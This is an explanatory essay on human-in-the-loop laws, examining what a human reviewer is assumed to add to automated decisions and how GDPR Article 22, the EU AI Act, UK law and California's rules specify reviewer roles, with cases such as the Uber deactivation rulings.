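# What human-in-the-loop laws assume the human adds, and whether they specify it

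## What a human-in-the-loop mandate is and what the human might add

A human-in-the-loop mandate is a law, rule or official policy that requires a person to take part in, review or be able to stop a decision made with an automated system. Such mandates now cover lending, medical care, schooling, policing, employment and the use of weapons. The phrase is older than these laws, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the person in the loop has to prevent harm. In autonomous weapons, the person has to authorise a grave act, and in machine learning, people's answers are used to train the system. Lawmakers who require only "human review" could have any of these different jobs in mind.

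Suppose a bank's scoring model rates a loan application as too risky, and a rule requires a loan officer to review the decision before the bank sends the refusal letter. The rule could have any of four different purposes, and its wording may fit all of them.

The officer might be there to improve decisions by using her judgment. For example, she reads the file, notices that the model has treated one disputed medical bill as a habit of missing payments, and approves a loan that the bank would have refused by mistake. She adds no judgment if the results would be the same without her. EU guidelines from 2018, repeated in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, treat a decision as fully automated if someone routinely applies a machine-made profile with no actual influence on the result. Agreement with the model proves little by itself,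 since a reviewer should nearly always agree with a very accurate model. Frequent overrides don't prove judgment either, since she could be reversing refusals at random. A check on her judgment has to compare her overrides with the model's known errors. At the extreme, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software that AI models write and test, says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing.

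She might instead be there to answer for the refusal. If it proves unlawful or careless, the applicant, a regulator or a court can question her and perhaps penalise her. She could provide this accountability without improving any decision. It is absent if nobody can find out who approved the refusal, or if she can give no reasons for it. It is also absent if she takes the blame for a result she could not have changed, a position that the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

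Another possible purpose, separate from accuracy or blame, rests on the view that only a person may make certain decisions about another person, however good the machine is. The officer then contributes moral standing, just by being a moral agent who decides about another human. This contribution is clearly missing if no human considered the applicant at all. The case is less clear if the officer clicked through two hundred refusals in an hour. It depends on whether a human must have attended to this applicant or only been somewhere in the chain, which log files cannot settle.

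Finally, the officer might have only a veto, meaning that she can stop the letter but has no duty to read the file. This is the smallest of the four contributions and the easiest to check, since someone can try to stop a letter and see whether it still goes out. The officer has no veto if the stop comes too late to matter, or if using it would have such bad consequences for her that she never will.

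A bank officer who spends four seconds on each application before signing the refusal can veto the decision and is, on paper, accountable for it. But she adds no judgment, and whether she adds moral standing is disputed. A statute that requires only "human review" does not specify which of these things the bank must make sure she adds.

### Gates, switches and questions

People who write about automation distinguish a human *in* the loop from a human *on* the loop. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person acts, so a refusal letter waits until an officer signs it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene, so the letter goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it. An established scale of automation lists these arrangements as neighbouring levels, five and six, but Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that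 the person's causal role changes in kind between them.

Under these definitions, an officer whose signature is required is in the loop even if she signs mechanically, so a mandate to put a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that anyone exercises judgment. A person on the loop who watches closely and rightly leaves every output alone doesn't change any of them. Her value lies in what she would have done with a bad one. Records from periods when the machine made no mistakes therefore can't distinguish her from a colleague who wasn't paying attention. To tell them apart, somebody has to look at cases where the machine was wrong.

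Baum and Laux also distinguish a reviewer who forms her own view and then compares it with the machine's from one who thinks *through* the machine. A radiologist who reads the mammogram herself is doing the first, while a surgeon whose headset overlays a digital image on the patient's tissue is doing the second. A loan officer who sees only the score and the model's stated reasons for it is closer to the surgeon, which matters if the rule depends on her being an independent check.

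*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models human-in-the-loop decisions mathematically as an oracle machine, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, and continue with the answer. The decision process is the program *T*, the human's way of answering is a function *f*, and together they compute *T^f*. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. The power to halt the program without any output does not count. The paper distinguishes three arrangements by counting their real queries, and illustrates them with a route planner in a car.

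- *Trivial monitoring* has no real queries. The planner offers one route and the driver accepts or rejects it. Unless the driver halts the process, *T^f* gives the same output whatever *f* is.
- *Endpoint action* has exactly one, at the end, and the human's answer is the output. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. (Computability theorists call this a many-one reduction.)
- *Involved interaction* has more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. Driver and planner go back and forth about when to leave, where to stop and what to optimise. (This is a Turing reduction.)

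The boundaries are less clear in practice. A driver can answer twenty yes-or-no questions but can't choose from a list of 2^20 routes (just over a million), even though the two tasks are formally equivalent.

A fatal crash in March 2018 shows how little trivial monitoring can add. An Uber test car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel who could brake or steer but could not otherwise alter the system's decisions. The car's sensors detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system misclassified her for most of that time and warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision, which is roughly human reaction time. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. The power to intervene was close to useless by the time the warning came, yet criminal and civil liability fell on the operator and not on the company.

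Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each real query reveals a little of how the machine works and gives human values another chance to influence the result. The argument is theoretical, and the formalism places no condition on the quality of the answers, so *f* could be a coin toss. The failures they list include fatigue and biases that build up over a long exchange. They also note that the more often human and machine exchange control, the harder it becomes to establish whose input caused a bad result. If they are right, a designer who allows more human judgment may make accountability harder to establish, and a mandate that assumes both judgment and accountability needs to specify how much of each it requires.

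### Nine roles, and the trap

In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) give the fullest list of roles a person might play in the loop. They use the phrase "human in the loop" broadly, for any individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision, effective or not. They list nine roles and stress that one person often fills several. Most, but not all, of these roles fall under the four contributions.

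| Role | What the person is there for | Nearest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, fit the output to the individual case, or counter bias | Judgment |
| Resilience | To take over or shut down when the system fails | Veto, with judgment if the person must take over |
| Justificatory | To give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | Accountability, in part |
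| Dignitary | To spare people from being treated as objects | Moral standing |
| Accountability | To bear liability or censure | Accountability |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about the risk | None |
| Friction | To slow the process down | None, though a veto may also cause delay |
| Warm body | To keep a job in human hands | None |
| Interface | To help people use the system | None |

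Most people think first of the human's role in correcting errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and to begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent in cases that a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may not have resembled the others, and even 44 per cent is too high an error rate for human review to be a good safeguard. Correction can also mean adapting a result to the person concerned. A program that calculates the risk of an operation may assume that a blood transfusion is available, but a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can discard that assumption.

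The dignitary role corresponds to moral standing only in its strong form, in which a human's involvement by itself makes the decision less objectifying. In the weaker form, the human preserves dignity by hearing the details of the applicant's case or giving her a way to object, and these contributions are forms of judgment and accountability. A person who defends a mandate in the language of dignity may hold either version, and the two call for different laws.

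Some roles outside the four contributions are legitimate. A regulator could use human approval of individual trades as friction to slow high-frequency trading. An interface worker, such as a tax adviser who enters a client's details into specialised software, may help people without deciding anything. The warm body role makes it harder to infer a law's purpose from its text. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals who want to keep their jobs often argue that they must stay to catch errors. That is sometimes true, but lawmakers concerned about errors could also require a better algorithm, and the job-protecting argument tends to keep that option from being considered.

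Each role also requires something different of the person. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions must understand how the machine reached them but doesn't need to be able to change them. Someone who is there to absorb liability may only need to be present, with no power over the result.

Crootof and colleagues say legislators often skip this step because of the "MABA-MABA trap", the mistaken assumption that adding a person to a machine produces a system with the strengths of both. The name comes from lists that engineers once drew up of what "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". It is roughly true that machines are fast and consistent and that people are flexible and good with context, but combining them creates new sources of error, such as botched handovers, misread displays and skills that fade from disuse.

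Giving humans more control can make a system more dangerous, as it did on the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain. In August 2017 the ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that manual mode removed safeguards and let the helmsmen transfer steering from one station to another without realising it. A display showed which station had control, but in type too small for them to notice. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide.

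People and machines can still work well together. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that teams of humans and chess programs did, at least for a time, beat either playing alone. They also point to railways, nuclear power and medical devices as fields where American regulators already draw on research into how operators and equipment interact. They object to assuming that the benefit comes automatically. This objection applies mainly when the human is meant to add judgment, since a legislature that wants a human decision for the sake of moral standing could knowingly accept some loss of accuracy.

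### What lawmakers have written

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. He searched recent legislation, academic work, news reports, and the paperwork for two controversial kinds of American risk-assessment tool, one used in criminal justice and the other in child welfare. Twenty-three of the documents were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned the risk tools. Because the documents are not a random sample, their wording is more informative than these proportions.

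Twenty of the documents, all legislation, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The model for these rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Read literally, such a rule stops applying once a human takes even a nominal part, which gives an agency a reason to hire someone just to approve the algorithm's decisions. Fourteen emphasise the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm. Only seven require human input to be "meaningful", and Green found no precise definition of the word in any of them. They do suggest that it might require a reviewer to have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output.

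The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has since defined meaningful oversight, though not in a statute. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes such oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Under this definition, the human's contribution is essentially judgment. A reviewer who is there only to give the applicant a human decision-maker, and doesn't make decisions more accurate, would not meet the definition, even while doing everything the mandate's supporters hoped for.

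The research Green reviewed suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies describe, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed tools look safe and shift blame for failures from agency heads and vendors to frontline staff. He uses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, to show the confusion in such policies. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the program. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to consult one that may only accompany a sentence they would have reached anyway.

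Green proposes replacing blanket oversight rules with a requirement that an agency justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval before using it. The proposal is a strong reply to mandates justified by the human's judgment, but a weaker one to mandates justified by the human's moral standing, because a person who misses errors still has that standing.

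US legislatures have since tried new approaches. Khan (2026) sorts recent bills and laws into four types in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an essay the Social Science Research Council published in August. The wording of these bills and laws varies widely, from "review" to "meaningful review" to "affirmative review", and the differences don't correspond to the four types.

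*Simple human review* requires the least. A 2025 Virginia law states that AI may not make critical criminal-justice decisions without some "human involvement". Under some bills of this type, a business need not disclose that it used AI to produce a document if a human has reviewed it, even cursorily. *Worker-in-command* provisions give the worker the right to reject, modify or override the output. A California bill on critical infrastructure would grant "unimpeded authority" to do so, and an earlier version would also have barred employers from setting performance metrics that push workers to agree with the model. Bills that *enhance the weight of worker evaluation* specify more of what the reviewer must do. Another California bill, on hiring, firing and promotion, would require the reviewer to gather independent evidence about the worker before relying on an algorithm's recommendation. The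 last type *protects essential functions* by reserving them for people, as an Illinois bill would do for nursing assessments and care plans.

Measured against the four contributions, simple review guarantees a human's presence and leaves the rest unspecified. Worker-in-command bills guarantee a veto and protect it from the employer. Only the evidence-gathering bills require something like judgment. The purpose of the reserved functions is harder to identify, because a legislator could support the Illinois bill to protect patients' safety, their dignity or nurses' jobs, and the text would be the same. Another California bill would shield healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. That may well be fair to nurses, but it separates two contributions that people usually assume go together, because the human in the loop would not answer for the error.

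### Six questions to put to a mandate

The purpose of a mandate is often unstated, but its provisions can still reveal which contribution it could secure. Six questions draw this out.

1. What triggers the mandate?
2. Where does the person stand in the process?
3. What does the person see, and for how long?
4. What may the person do?
5. What competence does the law require?
6. What shows that the person contributed?

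The second and third questions are linked because a person's position determines what she can notice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) shows this for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Someone who approves the overall plan cannot catch a mistake in one detailed instruction, while someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that people who must approve every decision start rubber-stamping when there are many, and that monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades. A person who reviews only aggregate results notices harm to individuals late.

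The fifth question concerns competence, which comes in two kinds that laws can easily confuse. Subject competence is skill in the field of the decision, as shown by a medical licence or years of experience in underwriting. Oversight competence is skill in noticing when a particular automated system is wrong and acting on it. Khan distinguishes them by asking whether the worker is a credentialed specialist and whether she has the training to understand the system and interpret its results. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly whatever their level of experience, even though all of them had subject competence.

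Reviewers still need expertise. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the ability to do the task unaided a condition of real review. This seems right, because a loan officer who couldn't assess an application herself would have no judgment of her own to compare with the score. But oversight also requires more than expertise. Sterz and colleagues (2024), cited by Chiodo and colleagues, list four conditions: an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on one's own judgment, the power to intervene, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. A professional licence doesn't certify any of these for a particular system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training on cases where the system is known to have erred, which comes closer.

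The sixth question is the hardest for a legislator to answer in a statute. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be *able* to override them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that this is a standard of capability, which a regulator can verify no better than a client can. A signature shows that the loan officer was there, but not whether she would have caught a wrongful refusal. To learn that, the bank or its regulator has to give her a mix of wrongful and correct refusals, and count both the errors she corrects and the correct refusals she overturns.

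## General laws on automated decisions in Europe, the United Kingdom and California

Article 22 of the GDPR applies in every sector in the EU. Article 22(1) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Regulators read this right as a prohibition, so a bank that automates loan refusals must comply even if no applicant complains. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives fully automated credit scoring and recruitment as examples of what the article covers.

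The rule descends from Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), was inspired by French law. In 1992 the European Commission defended the draft directive partly by warning that a machine's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility, a problem known as automation bias. Yet the resulting rule applies only when no human decides at all, so it doesn't cover the decision-maker the Commission described.

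### The two people in Article 22

Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

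Article 22 can therefore involve a human in two different roles. A loan officer who takes part before the refusal keeps the decision outside the prohibition. A reviewer looks at the case after a lawful automated refusal, when the applicant has asked for a human. This second arrangement puts the burden on the applicant, who has to know that the decision was automated and think it worth objecting. It is still widespread, and Green found a right to human intervention after the fact in twelve of the policies he collected.

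The article sets no standard for either person. The EU's data protection authorities tried to supply one in their 2018 guidelines. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Uber rulings, summarises them as requiring that the involvement be more than symbolic and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, that person should also consider all the relevant data, and organisations should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. A reviewer who responds to a complaint should reassess the whole case, including anything new the applicant has supplied.

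An auditor can check the loan officer's authority from her job description and from what the bank's software lets her change. Her competence is harder to check. The guidelines don't specify whether they mean competence in the subject or in oversight, and they set no test for either, though Spain's regulator has since suggested testing with forced errors.

The word "solely" also limits the article's reach. Much automated decision-making only supplements human judgment, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* concludes that such systems appear to escape the prohibition. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in the *SCHUFA* case by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the required level of human involvement is still unclear, and that an outsider can almost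 never establish that a human really made the decision.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have replaced people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may make them. It would also have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, where the member states negotiate, circulated a presidency compromise text on 20 February 2026, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise no longer included the change to Article 22. Negotiations on the GDPR amendments were continuing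 after the AI part of the package became law in July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. Article 22 therefore still had its original wording that summer.

### What a court wanted to know about Uber's reviewers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three related cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that Article 22 did not apply because people had made the final decisions. According to Uber's description of the process, reported in the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then decided. Uber said its internal protocols required these employees to analyse facts besides the software's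 output.

In 2021 a lower court had accepted Uber's description of its review process. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that Uber told the court its specialists investigated each fraud signal and that two of them had to agree before an account was permanently closed, which is a demanding safeguard on paper.

The appeal court wanted evidence that human review had taken place. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and in three of the four cases the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the driver or heard the driver's side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team in Kraków spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. According to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement from the organisation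 that brought the cases, the court also noted that Uber had not made clear the employees' "qualifications and level of knowledge". The court concluded that the employees' part had not been shown to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, so the court found it plausible enough that a human had really intervened.

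The ruling is useful because the court made Uber prove the human's contribution and did not accept a description of the procedure as proof. But all the evidence it looked for concerned the process. An interview shows that someone met the driver, but the interviewer might have already decided, and the court did not ask how often the team cleared drivers whom the software had wrongly flagged. It considered the employees' qualifications only as evidence of whether a human had decided at all. If Uber had produced their training records, the court would have found no standard in Article 22 for how much training was enough.

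The fourth driver also lost the right to learn how the algorithm worked. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but the court held that this covers only solely automated decisions. Under this reading, a company that adds a credible human reviewer also removes the affected person's right to that information. Metikoš criticises the reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human finally makes, and he notes that Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. The other three drivers kept the right, but enforcing it took longer. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, records a further ruling in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply, with a penalty of €584,000.

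A much larger sanction followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The authority had investigated Uber's conduct from 2018 to 2022 after complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems had suspended accounts automatically for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently when ratings stayed low. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practice but has appealed, and there was still no final judgment in October, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

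The fine is evidence that regulators will enforce Article 22, but it does little to clarify what counts as real human review. CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" (*Automated decisions*, 2026). The court in 2023 faced a harder question because Uber could cite the involvement of two employees.

### The AI Act's overseer

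The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI systems largely as products. Its most demanding rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in credit, hiring, education, policing, migration and the courts. The Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the bank's case, the provider might be a software company that sells the scoring model, and the bank is the deployer.

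Article 14 is mainly about the provider. The version described here is the one in force since 27 July 2026, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose of this oversight, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

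Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system makes recommendations to human decision-makers;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools are available for the purpose;
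- (d) decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Points (d) and (e) amount to a veto, which an inspector can test by pressing the stop button. Points (a) to (c) concern the mental work needed to use that veto well, which the provider has much less control over. A software company can put a warning about automation bias on every screen, but a loan officer who is aware of the bias may still give in to it on the two-hundredth file of the day.

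Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Article 26(3) otherwise leaves them free to organise their own resources.

Neither article defines competence or sets a minimum standard for it. A bank could therefore defend choosing an underwriter with twenty years' experience who has never seen the scoring model fail, or a recent graduate who has spent a week studying the model's failures but has never assessed a loan. The articles also don't set a minimum amount of training, a maximum caseload or the share of wrong outputs that the overseer must catch. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, may specify some of these requirements.

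This division of labour also creates a risk that neither company takes responsibility when the officer misses a wrongful refusal. The bank can blame a confusing screen, and the software company can blame the bank's staffing. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the software company's duties on oversight and automation bias suggest that both companies may also be jointly responsible under the GDPR, which would at least stop each from treating the reviewer as the other's concern.

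### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason, stated in Recital 73 in the Act's explanatory preamble, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person identified.

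A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose that each, working alone, would confirm one false match in five. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 4 per cent of false matches (0.2 × 0.2). If the second follows the first, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Requiring two independent reviewers to agree also means that fewer correct matches are confirmed. If each would confirm 95 per cent of correct matches, both will confirm only about 90 per cent.

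The rule's value therefore depends mostly on the two people verifying separately, because having two reviewers proves little by itself, as Uber's unanimous pair in Kraków showed. The Act does little to ensure that they work separately. Under Recital 73, it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically, and one of the two people can be the system's operator. Such a log doesn't show whether the second reviewer had already seen the first one's answer.

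The rule also has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to arrest or deportation, the kind of consequence that justifies the rule.

### Postponed duties and a softer one

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring or exam marking, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm White & Case says the delay gives businesses time to prepare while the technical standards and guidelines are still being written. For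 now, a bank's obligations on human review come from the GDPR and sectoral law.

The same regulation weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers providers and deployers of AI systems generally, not only high-risk ones. They previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. If a bank runs a course and a loan officer learns nothing from it, the bank has a better defence than before. This matters because Article 4 already applied before the postponement and was the nearest thing in the Act to a general duty on competence.

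The Commission is stricter about whether adding a human changes a system's classification. Under Article 6(3), a system used in a sensitive area can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, under the Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026, a system does not qualify by having a person approve each output if that person cannot in fact overturn it. Such a nominal reviewer might still be enough to escape the wording of Article 22.

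### A person in the decision or an overseer outside it

Baum and Laux argue that the two EU laws require people to play different causal roles. They call a person's role in the loop *constitutive*, because the process cannot produce a decision without her, and a person's role on the loop *corrective*. Article 22, read naturally, requires a constitutive role, since a decision made without a human is solely automated. They hold that Article 14 requires a corrective one, because overseeing a process means supervising it from outside.

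They then ask how much each position protects people. Under the wording of Article 22, mechanically clicking "approve" could be enough human involvement. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, can consciously monitor the system and can intervene, and who thereby substantially reduces the risks it creates. A well-prepared overseer who takes no part in the decision may therefore protect applicants better than someone who signs it off with little attention. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define because there is no agreed measure of when a system is safe enough.

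One person can hold both roles, and at a small lender she may have to. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this, because she would be overseeing a process she takes part in, and her routine involvement may make it harder for her to judge that process critically. They suggest having someone else review patterns across many decisions, or designing the software to show her where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

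The contrast explains why the wording of Article 22 has been so easy to satisfy in form, but it oversimplifies how both articles work in practice. Regulators and the Amsterdam court have interpreted Article 22 to require far more than the presence of a human. Uber's two employees had to approve each closure, which made their role constitutive, yet Uber still lost three of the four cases. Article 14 requires providers only to make oversight possible, so a provider may comply even if the bank's overseer later fails to monitor the system.

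The AI Act also contains constitutive rules. No one may act on a face match until two people have confirmed it, so each of them is necessary to the decision. Article 26(10) bars the police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recorded footage. Article 14(4)(b) singles out systems that advise human decision-makers, so its drafters evidently expected some overseers to make the decisions themselves.

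Complying with Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not guarantee compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank employee who monitors automated refusal letters and stops the bad ones might provide all the oversight that Article 14 envisages. But an applicant whose letter she did not stop can still argue that the refusal was solely automated. The bank would need to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22, with its right to human intervention, or have a person take part in every refusal.

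### "Meaningful" in the UK, three conditions in California

The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The requirement that involvement be meaningful is therefore in the UK statute, whereas the EU has it only in guidance.

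The statute does not define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision by profiling, and it lets the government make regulations on what counts as meaningful. A minister could use this power to require trained reviewers with time to read each file, or to declare that a quick procedure is enough. The 2023 version of the UK regulator's guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, is close to the EU's guidance. Under that UK guidance, reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, should weigh it with other factors, and should not apply it routinely.

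The Act also changed the default, so organisations may now make solely automated decisions unless those decisions rely on sensitive data. *Unequal Uncertainty* notes that this permission covers most predictions about consumer credit and reoffending. Article 22C gives the person affected information about the decision and a right to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For most British borrowers, the law is therefore no longer designed to have a human decide before credit is refused, but they can ask for human intervention afterwards.

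According to the same paper, critics find the reform ambiguous and fear that it rewards token human involvement. If a lender can show that an employee was meaningfully involved, Article 22C does not apply, and neither does the right to meaningful information about the algorithm's logic, which the Act has tied to that article. The statute leaves regulators, courts and ministers to decide what the lender has to show.

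California's rules are the most specific of these laws about what the reviewer must do. The state's privacy agency finalised them in September 2025 under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include those on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Section 7001 of the regulations then defines human involvement by three conditions, all of which the reviewer must meet. She must

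1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Even an experienced underwriter fails the first condition if she doesn't understand what the score measures, and even a senior loan officer fails the second if she signs refusals without opening the files. The first condition is a rare attempt to put something like oversight competence into binding law, since it requires knowledge of the particular system rather than of the profession. It is still modest, because someone who can interpret a score may not be able to tell when it is wrong, and the definition requires no training or test to establish either ability.

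If the bank's officer meets all three conditions, the rules don't cover the scoring model, and the applicant has no right under them to notice, an opt-out or an explanation. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially facilitates a human's decision, but the agency dropped this during the rulemaking. A business that automates the decision can, in many cases, avoid offering an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who understands the output and has the authority to overturn the decision. As in the UK, the person affected has to request the review.

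### The contributions these laws assume

Each of these laws relies on a different mix of the four contributions. The mix is easier to infer from what a law permits than from the rights language around it.

| Rule | When the person acts | Competence required | Contribution assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(1) | Before the decision | None in the text; "competence" to change the decision in guidance | Moral standing in the text, judgment in guidance and case law |
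| GDPR Article 22(3) | Afterwards, on request | The same | Judgment, and a hearing for the person affected |
| AI Act Articles 14(1)–(4) and 26(2) | While the system runs | "Necessary competence, training and authority", undefined | Judgment and a veto |
| AI Act Article 14(5) | Before anyone acts on a match | The same, for two people | Judgment, with some accountability |
| UK Articles 22A–22C | Before the decision, or afterwards on request | Undefined; ministers may specify what is meaningful | Judgment |
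| California's definition | Before the decision | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | Judgment, with the authority to act on it |

Article 22(1) is the one rule here that makes much sense as a claim that only a person has the moral standing to make such decisions, because its wording rules out a fully automated loan refusal even if the machine is more accurate than any loan officer. The exceptions weaken that reading. A person might waive the right to a human decision by consenting, but the article also lets a legislature allow fully automated decisions for everyone, without their consent. If only a person may make such decisions, it is hard to see how a statute could make a machine's decision acceptable.

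Article 14(2) of the AI Act justifies human oversight entirely by the risks it reduces, so a human overseer who reduces none has failed. The California definition also emphasizes what the human does, since it depends on their analysis of the case. The meaning of "meaningful" in the UK statute is not yet settled, so the statute could support either the view that human involvement matters in itself or the view that it matters for what it achieves.

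None of these laws does much to hold the individual reviewer accountable. The duties and fines fall on the bank or the software company, and a loan officer who approves a wrongful refusal answers at most to her employer, under employment law. The face-matching rule comes closest to an exception, because Article 12 of the AI Act requires the logs of such systems to identify the people who verified each match, so an investigator could at least find out whom to question.

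## Medicine: clinicians who use AI to diagnose and prescribe

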